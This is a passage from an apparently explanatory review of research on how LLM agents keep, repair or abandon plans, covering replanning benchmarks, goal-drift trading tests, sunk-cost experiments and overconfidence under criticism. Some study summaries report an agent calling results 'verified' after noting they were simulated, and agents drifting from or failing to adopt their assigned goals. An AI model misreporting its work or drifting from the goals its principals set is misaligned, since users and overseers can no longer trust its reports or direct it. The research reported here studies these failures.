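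In a serial plan, the damage also varies around the average, from ten affected steps if the break is at the first step to one if it is at the last. Leaving the outside option aside, an agent that knows where the break is should repair the plan if it falls in the last three steps when $\sigma = 0$, or the last five when $\sigma = 0.25$. An agent that doesn't know has to act on the average. Finding out first is worth up to 0.24 when $\sigma = 0$ and up to 0.80 when $\sigma = 0.25$. It is worth nothing when the steps are independent, because the damage is always the same. Tewari proves more generally that measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision.

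### Tracing what a change affects

To use any such rule, an agent has to work out which steps a change has affected. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies this for cases where the user changes the request partway through. In one example, an agent has searched for hotels and filtered them by location and then by rating when the user asks for somewhere near the airport. The rating filter's rule hasn't changed, but the list it was applied to is out of date.

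An agent that looks only at each step's own rule cannot tell this case from one where the list is still good. Chowdhury proves that any fixed policy limited to that information must sometimes reuse stale results or discard valid ones. In tests on 188 artificial plans, gpt-4o decided step by step whether to keep, patch or discard earlier results, and it achieved 28% of the possible savings and reused 30 stale results. When it only had to identify what the user had changed, and an ordinary program traced the consequences, it achieved all the savings and reused no stale results. Two other models also achieved all the savings this way.

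All three models were old by 2026. The method also needs a complete record of which steps depend on which, and an agent that has only its transcript may have to work out those dependencies. On another benchmark, where users phrased their changes more naturally, the method achieved 90% of the savings, compared with 44% for judging each step separately.

### Keeping a plan the agent would no longer choose

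If planning takes so little effort that $c_P$ falls towards zero, and nobody relies on the plan, the threshold also falls towards zero and the agent should make a new plan after every disturbance. Tewari concludes that, as language models make planning easier, the only reason left to keep a plan is the burden that changing it would put on others.

This conclusion assumes that a new plan is the best one available. Language models don't always produce such a plan, and a new one may contain new mistakes or throw away finished work. An extended version of the model allows replanning to fail, which has the same effect as making it use more resources. So when a planner is unreliable, there can be good reason to keep the existing plan even if replanning takes almost no computing time.

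The rule so far covers a single disruption that the agent must respond to. In a second model, Tewari lets small mismatches between plan and world build up, and the agent can leave them unfixed. If every change has a minimum cost, the agent should tolerate some mismatch before acting, even if that means keeping a plan it would not choose if it were starting again. Each repair also adds "patch debt", a lasting cost of working with a heavily patched plan. If this debt grows large enough, the agent should stop patching and make a new plan. Tewari assumes that repairs always add to the debt, although some repairs simplify a plan.

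When disruptions became more frequent, the best policy tolerated more mismatch in 22 of 25 numerical trials, apparently because a repaired plan would soon need repairing again. Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did best in a fast-changing world, but that experiment varied how often an agent reconsidered, which took time. Tewari's agent always knows the state of its plan and only decides whether to change it, so the two results need not conflict. In an unstable world, it can make sense to check a plan more often and still require a stronger reason to change it.

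### Repair and replanning on 700 disrupted trips

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of fixing travel itineraries after a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. In 500 cases one booking failed, and 125 of these had no solution because the traveller required a hotel that was no longer available. In another 200 cases, all solvable, two or three bookings failed at once.

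The study tested three methods. *Full replanning* used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements, then a constraint solver to build an itinerary without trying to preserve the old one. *Hierarchical repair* reused the structure of the old plan, without a language model, and tried a wider repair if a small one failed. *Local editing* used a language model to add, replace or delete individual items. The table gives results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model.

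| | Full replanning | Hierarchical repair | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure: solvable trips fixed | 96.0% | 95.7% | 83.7% |
| One failure: impossible trips recognised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several failures: trips fixed | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Changes per fixed trip, one failure | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Changes per fixed trip, several failures | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

No method was best on every measure. With DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.8 Flash, replanning fixed about 85% of the trips that had several failures, and hierarchical repair fixed more. Tewari interprets this as consistent with the threshold rule, since replanning did best only when the damage was greater and the planner was strongest.

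The agreement is weak evidence. Tewari used the benchmark to illustrate the theory, and placed its results on a diagram by judgement without estimating any of the costs. Replanning's lead is also small. It fixed 186 trips and hierarchical repair fixed 178; 19 were fixed only by replanning and 11 only by repair. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Twelve of hierarchical repair's 22 failures reached the five-minute time limit.

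The results also don't support the idea that damage spreads through a plan. On average, successful repairs and local edits changed almost exactly one item for each failed booking. This is partly because the hierarchical method considered substitutes only for the failed bookings. But it fixed 96% of the solvable trips with one failure, so in nearly all of them replacing the failed booking left the rest of the trip intact. Tewari accepts that $d$ overstates the damage when a good substitute exists. In the stationery shop, for example, an order from the second supplier lets the shop keep its promise to the school, even though that promise depended on the first order.

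The benchmark better supports assigning a cost to each change. With one failure, replanning and hierarchical repair were equally successful, so even a small cost per changed booking favours repair. With several failures, replanning fixed more trips, by four percentage points, but changed about seven more bookings per trip. Ignoring computing costs, if a completed trip is worth £1,000 and a failed one nothing, repair is then better when changing a booking costs more than about £6.

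In the benchmark, an agent drops a goal by recognising that a trip is impossible, and the share of impossible trips affected which method ranked higher. With DeepSeek, replanning fixed 338 of the 375 solvable trips and local editing fixed 318. But replanning recognised only 85 of the 125 impossible trips, while local editing recognised them all and had the higher overall score. At these rates, replanning would have scored higher if fewer than about one trip in seven had been impossible, instead of one in four.

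Yuan and colleagues warn that the methods differed in how much of the plan they changed and in other ways, including the feedback they received and the substitutes they could consider. The researchers also assigned each method its strategy in advance, so none had to decide whether to repair a trip or plan it again.

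## Agents that keep a plan after the evidence has turned against it

Suppose the shop agent takes the order status "confirmed" to mean that the notebooks have arrived, and plans Friday on that basis. When the stock tool reports ten notebooks, the agent decides that the count must be out of date. When a customer complains about an empty shelf, it replies that the staff haven't unpacked yet. It explains away each new piece of evidence instead of revising its first reading, and keeps selling notebooks the shop doesn't have.

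This agent never believed the stock count, so its failure was one of judgement. If it had believed the count and run the weekend discount anyway, the failure would have been one of commitment. Many experiments record only that the agent carried on, so we can't tell from their results which failure occurred.

### Settling on an interpretation early

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of early settling inside the model instead of in its text. They had Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, many of which require combining facts from several documents. It answered each question ten times, with some randomness in its choices. At the fourth pass through the loop they recorded the *hidden state*, a list of 8,192 numbers that one layer of the network computes at the last token. They then compared every pair of runs on the same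 question:

$$\text{Sim} = \binom{n}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state in run $i$, and $n$ is the number of runs, so ten runs give 45 pairs. The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction. A high average means the runs have reached similar internal states, which Mehta and Datta call *representational commitment*.

One study tested the prediction that runs with similar states at step four would behave alike over the whole task, mainly by measuring how much the number of steps varied between runs. Questions with more similar states had less variation (correlation −0.35), and similarity accounted for about 12% of the differences in variation between questions. Two other models showed the same pattern. The correlation was stronger on a second set of questions (−0.83) but disappeared on the harder half of the HotpotQA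 questions.

Much of the correlation arose because the internal measure reflected whether the runs had found the same pages. Runs that retrieved similar text behaved alike (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text, the hidden states had no detectable predictive power.

As with copies of an agent that vote, agreement between runs doesn't show that their answer is right. On 21 questions, the agent was nearly always marked wrong but usually gave the same answer each time. Its hidden states were about as similar on these questions (0.93) as on the 62 it mostly got right (0.90). Strict marking weakens this comparison. In a later experiment on the same 100 questions, Mehta and Datta also accepted near matches and counted 92% of the standard agent's answers as correct. Many of the answers marked wrong on the 21 questions may therefore have been right but worded differently.

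In that later experiment, the researchers also told the agent at step three to commit to a reasoning strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than when it received filler text of the same length, but its accuracy was no better. It scored 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% with neither.

Settling early is harmful only if it stops an agent from making a useful revision. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they never observed an agent rejecting a correction. They compared separate runs, so they cannot tell whether an agent that settled early disbelieved contradicting evidence, ignored it, or never saw any.

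*Ask WhAI* (2025) comes closer, because it asked agents what they believed. The agents played doctors who added notes to a shared medical record. Early notes strongly influenced later agents even when new findings contradicted those notes, and hiding the notes reduced the effect. The agents changed their minds most reliably when a moderator or a prompt pointed out a contradiction and asked them to address it. Because the agents' beliefs themselves were slow to change, this looks like a failure to weigh the evidence, though it comes from a simulated case.

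An agent's first chance to correct a plan may be its best. In *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that feedback corrected wrong directions mainly in the first round. The researchers had planted those directions, so the correction rates may not apply to an agent's own mistakes.

### Building a plan on guesses

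An agent that lacks information can either plan only as far as it can see or guess the rest and plan all the way to the goal. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches. In one game, an agent has to fetch a coin from a building with nine rooms. It knows which room holds the coin but not how the rooms connect.

A *conservative* agent used only the connections it had seen. It moved to a new room, looked around and extended its plan. An *aggressive* agent guessed the missing connections, planned the whole route, and replanned when the game rejected a move. In some runs the aggressive agents received hints, for example that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86% of the buildings. The table averages results for DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B over 100 buildings, with the model writing the route itself.

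| | Conservative | Aggressive, no hints | Aggressive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Failed attempts per problem | 0.04 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Calls to the model per problem | 4.4 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Nearly every agent reached the coin because a rejected move left it where it was, with at least eight more attempts. The strategies differed in how many model calls and failed attempts they used. On these averages, aggressive planning with hints is the better choice overall if a failed attempt is less bad than making about 1.2 extra calls to the model. Without hints, the threshold is about a fifth of a call. A wrong click on a website might fall below the first threshold, but ordering the wrong notebooks would not.

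Agents that started aggressively and turned conservative after repeated failures fell in between, with 1.1 failed attempts and 2.9 calls when they had hints. The conservative agents never received hints, so comparing the first and last columns mixes the effect of the strategy with the effect of the hints. In a household game, conservative agents that wrote their own routes again failed less often and usually needed more calls.

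Huang and colleagues also report that models treat probable facts almost as certain ones. They base this on a second version of the experiment, in which the model described the building in a formal language and an ordinary program worked out the route. Aggressive agents often included the hinted connections in this description, especially the most probable ones. But the description could only list a connection or leave it out, so the agent couldn't record a probability of 86%, and the instructions told it to infer whatever was missing. Under those rules, listing the most likely connection is a reasonable guess, as long as the agent removes it when it turns out to be wrong.

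Gemini-3-Flash sometimes put a likely connection back into its description after seeing that the connection wasn't there. When given hints, it made more failed attempts that contradicted something it had already been told or observed, up from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. The other two models showed no such rise.

In this version of the experiment, the program took the route straight from the model's description, so the model could not act against that description and the failure had to come from it. Either the model still treated the connection as real, or it made a mistake when rewriting the file. DeepSeek-Flash made many such mistakes even as a conservative agent, when about 96% of its failed attempts came from a description that put the agent in the wrong room, typically because the model had copied the starting room instead of updating it.

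All the hints were accurate because the researchers had calculated them from the same buildings. The researchers did not test how long an agent would keep trusting a wrong hint.

### Contradictions that stay in the record

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs for evidence that should have warned the agents. In 68 of them (72%), the record contradicted the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the agent made the mistake. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. In one of the 19, an agent whose job was to check results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

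The 19 runs come closest to showing an agent that believed the feedback and carried on, but they are not clear cases, because an agent can write that a distance is simulated without realising that this invalidates its result. The 41 silent runs are harder to interpret, because the agent may have missed the evidence or dismissed it without writing anything down. The sample also leaves out every run in which an agent used the evidence and succeeded, so it shows what failures look like but can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore a warning.

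In 34 of the runs, the agent responded to the problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically the agent chose a different next action but kept the belief behind the old one, so it returned to the same loop in another form. Counting changes of plan would therefore overstate how flexible such an agent was.

When an agent doesn't mention something it has seen, it may often have missed why it matters. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers placed a solution to the task where agents would come across it, then used a language model to classify the reasoning of agents that saw the solution and didn't use it. On a software repair test, more than 96% of these cases had no mention of the solution in the agent's reasoning, for both models. If the agents had thought the solution was a trap,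 some of them would probably have written so. However, finding a ready-made solution is different from getting feedback that contradicts a plan, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out part of what influenced it.

An agent's trajectory sometimes shows where it went wrong. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that mistook a folder for a file while running a simulation of atoms. It blamed the resulting errors on the heating rate and, after three of them, had revised none of its six hypotheses. A second agent, which had to identify a molecule from laboratory measurements, proposed a structure that predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. It noted the discrepancy but still gave that structure as its final answer. The first agent misread its feedback, which is a failure of judgement. The second case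 looks like a failure of commitment, although the agent may have thought the discrepancy too small to matter. These two examples don't show how common each kind of failure is.

Having the agent write down what it believes and why can make such cases easier to interpret. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which an agent ties every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. A comparison agent that only planned and acted spent 83% of its steps running tests and none updating its beliefs, though it was not required to record its beliefs and may have revised some silently. With the protocol, an observer can compare what an agent claims to believe at each point with what it does next.

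### When the user changes the request

Evidence against a plan can also come from the user who set the task. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, took 165 tasks on working copies of websites and altered each opening request to omit a detail, get one wrong or include an extra one. They first ran the agent on the altered request alone. They then replayed the first 60% of that run, sent a message correcting the request, and let the agent continue. The table shows how often two of their six models satisfied the final request, with and without the message.

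| | Missing detail added | Wrong detail corrected | Extra detail withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with the message | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without it | 13% | 2% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3, with the message | 22% | 18% | 19% |
| Mistral Large 3, without it | 8% | 2% | 13% |

The middle column is the most informative, because an agent that ignored the correction would almost always fail. Claude Opus 4.5 must therefore have acted on the new detail in about half of the tasks. The retraction column is a weaker test, since the original plan would often have succeeded anyway.

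Zou and colleagues conclude that interruptions remain difficult for strong models, but they didn't run the agents with the complete, correct request from the start. A model that failed after an interruption might therefore have failed without one. Each model's success rate was similar for all three kinds of message, as one would expect if the tasks themselves were the main obstacle.

One of their examples does show an agent holding on to part of an old plan. A user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent had filled in a starting point and calculated a route, the user asked it to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. Zou and colleagues say that an agent may acknowledge a new instruction without updating the page to match. The shop agent does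 the same when it follows up with the supplier but leaves its discount running. We can't tell from the final answer whether the web agent thought it had updated the form or had forgotten that the times depended on it.

### Money and effort already spent

People sometimes continue a failing project because they have already put money or effort into it. Psychologists call this the sunk-cost fallacy, or *escalation of commitment* when people invest more. Experiments on it are well suited to studying belief because the researcher tells subjects the bad news directly, so they only have to respond to it.

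*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated a classic experiment with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model played a finance executive who gave $10 million to one of two divisions of a company. It then learned how that division had done over five years and divided another $20 million between the two. In the original experiment, people were most likely to keep backing a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model instead gave less to a failing division that it had chosen ($4.65 million) than to one that a predecessor had chosen ($5.18 million). Both amounts were much less than the roughly $14 million it gave after good results.

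Barkett and colleagues got very different results when they changed the social setting, but these results are less reliable. Two copies of the model backed the failing division in 99.2% of trials when they discussed the decision as equals, compared with 46.2% when one copy had the final say. The published averages for this experiment are inconsistent. The two groups were almost the same size and supposedly gave one division 99.2% and 46.2% of the money, so the overall average should be about 73%, not the reported 48.7%.

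In another version, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for over twenty years. The executive also had stock options tied to the division, an insecure job, a divorce and a child's university fees to pay. The model gave the division 69% of the money on average. There was no comparison group without these pressures, and the stock options alone gave the character a selfish reason to support the division.

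Two later studies found that past spending had little or no effect on choices. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested twelve versions of a sunk-cost question on gpt-oss-120B, and past spending never changed its answers by more than 1.9 percentage points. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) put similar questions to a model called Jev, which rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses. However, the probability Jev assigned to investing rose when money had already been spent, from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original wording and from zero to about 9% in an edited one. These increases were too small to change the answer, but they might have changed it if the decision had been closer.

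All of these experiments describe the past investment in a prompt. An agent on a long task has a record full of its own attempts, and the results look different in that setting. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compared models given a ready-made record of failed searches with models given a record of neutral documents from the same simulated world. Repeated dead ends are normally a reason to try something else, but eight of the nine models changed their search strategy less often after the failed searches. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven of them and larger for a Qwen model.

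The models may have kept to their plans because language models tend to continue whatever pattern their record contains, as Gumaan's small models did when they repeated failed calls. This is a simpler explanation than a human-like sunk-cost effect. If the models were attached to their own effort, they should have switched more readily when the record described the work as someone else's, but the Qwen model's switch rate was about 8 points lower in that case. The experiment measured only whether the models switched, so it can't distinguish a model that recognised the dead ends and repeated the pattern anyway from one that didn't recognise them.

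## Agents that abandon a sound decision

Suppose the first supplier's lorry has broken down, and a replacement will bring the notebooks on Saturday. On Thursday night the shop agent decides to wait for it and to email the school in the morning about Monday's delivery. Both decisions are sound, but the agent can still abandon them. After a day of routine ordering, it may return to its old habits and buy more notebooks. It may write "email the school" in its notes and never send the email. Or a customer may insist, without giving a reason, that the lorry will never come, and the agent may cancel the order.

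An observer can call any of these a failure of commitment only if they know the decision was still sound when the agent dropped it. Most experiments instead measure how far the agent departed from an instruction or an earlier plan, which is easier.

### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures *goal drift*, which is how far an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal over time. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It could not do both. If an agent put 80% of its money into stocks that suited its goal in an undisturbed run and 60% in a test run, its drift score was 0.2.

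In one test, a trading agent was told either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Over 30 quarters it received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, though none directly told it to change. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a judgement about what the firm wanted. If stakeholders keep complaining about pollution, a fund manager has some reason to think that profit is not the only thing that matters.

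In a second test, the agent had to pursue profits until it reached a target, then return on its own to its main goal of low emissions and sell its polluting stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. The agents generally drifted more by failing to act than by acting. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, put its new money into the right stocks but kept many of the polluting ones.

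An agent that keeps those stocks has abandoned its decision to return to low emissions, but it has also held on to its profit plan for too long. Its behaviour counts as abandonment or persistence depending on which decision the observer considers.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether the goal had lost influence because it was so far back in the text. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift fell sharply on nearly every measure, so distance alone was not the main cause. Next they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own turns with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these turns, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour.

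Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations between this test and the original one were not statistically significant. The test also measured a cruder kind of imitation, since an agent that copies random strings cannot trade at all, and the score counts this as drift even though the agent has not gone back to seeking profits. Still, the result fits the findings of Sinha and colleagues on wrong sums and Gumaan on failed calls, where models tended to continue what was already in their record.

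Sometimes the goal does disappear from the text. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that a harness can silently drop constraints when it shortens a long conversation, and Chen and colleagues count this among the causes of goal drift. An agent that has lost an instruction needs to see it again, but one that has stopped following an instruction still in its record may need a different remedy. Wang and colleagues put both failures in one category, which includes a web agent that forgets to look only for new products. Their counts therefore can't show which remedy agents need more often.

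### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When given firmly worded instructions, the models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, except for the older GPT-4o mini.

The newer models did worse when they had to continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering generally recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. All the models continued the same run, so the results may depend partly on its details.

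Menon and colleagues measured drift from the state of the portfolio at each step:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right).$$

Here $B$ is the money in each group of stocks. When the agent has invested everything, the score is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Suppose an agent inherits $100 million of wrong stocks and receives another $10 million each quarter. If it puts all the new money in the right stocks but never sells the old ones, its score after ten quarters is 0.5, even though it never bought a wrong stock.

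Something similar happened in the hardest version of the test. GPT-4o mini had sought low emissions for 32 quarters and should then have gone back to seeking profits. Most of the models that took over from it identified the right goal and bought profitable stocks with each new budget, but they did not sell the old stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten quarters.

These models were poor at undoing another agent's work, much like those that inherited errors in *SecondChance*, but it is less clear that they had abandoned a decision of their own. The instructions required them to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held. When the researchers left this requirement out of another takeover test, GPT-5-mini also failed to recover fully, so some models that kept the old stocks may have misunderstood the task.

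Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room, where most of them recovered much better, perhaps because the task was simpler. The test also shows why drift is not always a failure. The agent's instructions were to see insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to put the sickest first. A model that did so would have a high drift score, but few people would say it had abandoned a sound decision.

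### Removing the agent's list of commitments

If agents lose their goals among their own past actions, one remedy is to store the plan outside the conversation and have an ordinary program remind the agent of it at every step. Arjmandi (2026), an independent researcher, tested this in an August preprint, *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, with an agent that played games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to work out the rules themselves.

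In Arjmandi's system, the language model proposes goals, hypotheses and actions, and a program checks and stores them. The program also turns the stored goals into a plan, called the commitment store, for the agent to consult when it acts. Another component repeatedly reminds the model which object in the game each goal refers to. Arjmandi ran the system with and without each component, leaving the rest unchanged.

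When the store was off, the program still worked out the plan that the full system would have used, but didn't show it to the agent. The agent's actions could then be compared with that plan. A step counted as *abandonment* if the agent neither took the planned action nor acted on the planned object. It counted as a *binding error* if the agent took the planned action on the wrong object.

| | Abandonment | Binding error | Steps scored per run |
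|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.00 | 0.00 | up to 96 |
| Object reminders off | 0.00 | 0.00 | up to 72 |
| Commitment store off | 1.00 | 0.00 | up to 394 |
| Both off | undefined | undefined | none |

Removing the store shifted abandonment from one extreme to the other, but the experiment was very small, with one game and three runs for each of the first three conditions. Abandonment could be calculated in only two of the three runs without the store, because the third never produced the material for a plan. The 394 steps also came from a single run, so they are not independent tests.

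The design makes a large difference almost inevitable, because a program keeps the agent to the plan when the store is on, and the agent is scored against a plan it has never seen when the store is off. The agent could still see its goals, so the result suggests that a goal alone does not lead an agent to take the particular steps in this plan. But the agent never adopted the plan, so it cannot have abandoned it, and it may have been pursuing the same goal in another way.

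The experiment also could not have shown that removing the store leaves binding errors unchanged in an agent that is free to make them. Arjmandi explains that his program aims actions in every condition and catches those that land on the wrong object, so the binding error stayed at zero even when he switched off the component meant to prevent it.

There is no evidence that the plans were good either. Arjmandi prominently reports that the agent completed no levels in any of the 52 runs in the wider project, and he does not claim that the store improves performance. He has shown that a program can hold an agent to a plan and measure departures from it step by step. Testing whether this helps the agent succeed would require plans that can lead to a win.

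### Decisions that stay in the diary

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' actions with their own written plans. The agents played Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last more than 300 turns. They founded cities, chose research and dealt with rival civilisations through a set of 76 tools. They also kept a diary that included concrete plans for the next five to ten turns.

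The researchers used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract commitments from the diaries and check whether the agent had carried them out. The follow-through score over the next $K$ turns is

$$\text{RAG@}K = \frac{Y + 0.5P}{N},$$

where $Y$ is the number of commitments carried out, $P$ the number partly carried out, and $N$ the total. RAG stands for "reflection–action gap", but a higher score means a smaller gap. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the commitments and agreed with the language model on 92 of them.

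| | All three models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 turns | 40.8% | 50.0% | 44.1% | 33.6% |
| Within 10 turns | 57.7% | 65.8% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Within 20 turns | 63.4% | 68.4% | 66.9% | 57.3% |

The five-turn score understates how often agents followed through, because some plans were not due for ten turns. Allowing more time closed only part of the gap. The overall score rose by 17 percentage points between five and ten turns, but by only 6 points over the next ten. After 20 turns, agents had carried out 54% of their commitments fully, 18% partly and 28% not at all.

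Andrews and colleagues warn that the score cannot distinguish neglect from sensible replanning. If an agent plans to found a city and an enemy army then occupies the site, dropping the plan is good judgement, but it lowers the score as much as forgetting it would. They also did not measure how often a competent human player carries out such plans, so there is no standard for a good score.

Replanning could explain some of these unexecuted plans more easily than others. "Build campuses in new cities" depends on having new cities, and an agent might have a good reason to put off "Found second city". Skipping "Check victory progress" is harder to explain this way, because the check takes one tool call and remains useful throughout the game. In general, the agents made this check only once every 30 to 75 turns, although their guidance recommended it every 20. In 20 games that agents lost, a check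 would have revealed the winning rival at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of these, the agent did not check at all during the last 20 turns.

Even this does not prove that the agents forgot, since they may have thought that other calls mattered more. It also does not show that checking would have saved them. The follow-through scores come from 142 commitments in 13 games, which the researchers did not select at random, and the differences between models are within the margin of error. The agents also had to write a plan in the diary every turn, so they may have listed things they had no settled intention of doing. Failing to do those things would not be abandoning a decision.

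### Giving way to an objection

An objection can be a good reason to reopen a decision, so an experiment on whether models give way needs a standard for how much the objection should count. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) has such a standard. The researchers asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another language model had answered and how often that model was right, and let it answer again. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could choose its answer and stated accuracy.

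Suppose the first model is correct with probability $p$, and the adviser is right with probability $a$. If the adviser disagrees, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the first answer is still correct:

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}.$$

When an adviser disagrees, a model should switch its answer only if its initial confidence $p$ is less than the adviser's accuracy $a$, because only then should its confidence fall below one half. For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should drop to 73%, and it should keep its answer.

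Kumaran and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma 3 12B. They measured its confidence using the probabilities it gave to the two answers, adjusted to match how often it was right. In some trials the model could see its first answer when it answered again, and in others they had replaced it with "xx".

When the model could not see its first answer, it switched far too easily when an adviser disagreed. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss and should not change the model's answer, but the model switched more than half the time whenever its confidence was below 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, this threshold rose to 92% and 96%. By Bayes' rule, the three thresholds should have been 50%, 60% and 70%.

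Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when that answer was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, it switched in 39% of trials with the answer visible and 85% with it hidden. In an easy task where the researchers replaced its first answer with a wrong one, the model usually corrected the mistake, so it wasn't simply copying the text.

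### How one model can be stubborn and pliable

Kumaran and colleagues attribute these results to two separate biases. A model becomes more confident in an answer when it sees that it gave that answer, and it gives too much weight to disagreement. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed the model's confidence by about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had roughly the right effect. Sycophancy alone would probably have made the model overreact to both. The next table shows how far the model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

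| | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Adviser agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Adviser disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The bottom right cell looks fairly good only because the two biases work in opposite directions there. The model becomes overconfident when its answer is visible and the adviser doesn't object, and it loses too much confidence when the adviser objects and its answer is hidden. Agents could have both problems on a long task, where a decision may go unchallenged for hundreds of steps and then be lost when the harness shortens the record. The study didn't test such a task, though. Its questions were multiple choice, and the adviser gave no arguments.

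Seeing an answer had this effect only when the answer was presented as the model's own. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it in 33% of trials, about as often as when the answer was hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar "ownership bias" in six open-weight models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence.

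The same technique may not have the same effect on an agent's plans. In the experiment on failed searches, the Qwen model became less willing to change strategy when the record described the earlier work as someone else's.

Asking the agent how sure it is would not solve the problem either. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The probabilities the model assigns to possible answers are a better guide to whether it is right. A rule such as "keep your decision if you are at least 80% sure" could therefore protect the decisions the agent is most committed to, whether or not they are sound.

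Gemma 3 12B is a small model, but Kumaran and colleagues also found both biases in GPT-4o. They found that o1-preview stuck to visible answers too, though they could not measure its confidence. They suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential to criticism, but they did not test this. All of these models are old by the standards of 2026.

Two trading tests by Menon and colleagues show a similar contrast in a newer model acting as an agent. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sought profits for 15 quarters before the researchers edited its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Without extended reasoning, the model consistently kept seeking profits. In the second, its instructions were to seek profits, but a user message immediately afterwards told it to cut emissions, and it usually obeyed the user. The model favoured profits in the first test and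 low emissions in the second, so a fixed preference for one goal cannot explain both results.

In the first test, the model had a long record of its own trades and was not told that the goal had changed. In the second, it received an explicit request and had no history. The first result may be a failure of judgement, because the model may not have noticed the edit. With extended reasoning switched on, it usually adopted the new goal in the first test and followed its original instructions more often in the second.

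## Experiments that separate judgement from commitment

The trading tests did not show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the change to its instructions or read it and kept seeking profits. To tell such cases apart, an experiment must measure both what the agent believed when it acted and what it did. It also needs a *reference policy*, a way of acting that shows what a good decision-maker could have achieved with the same information.

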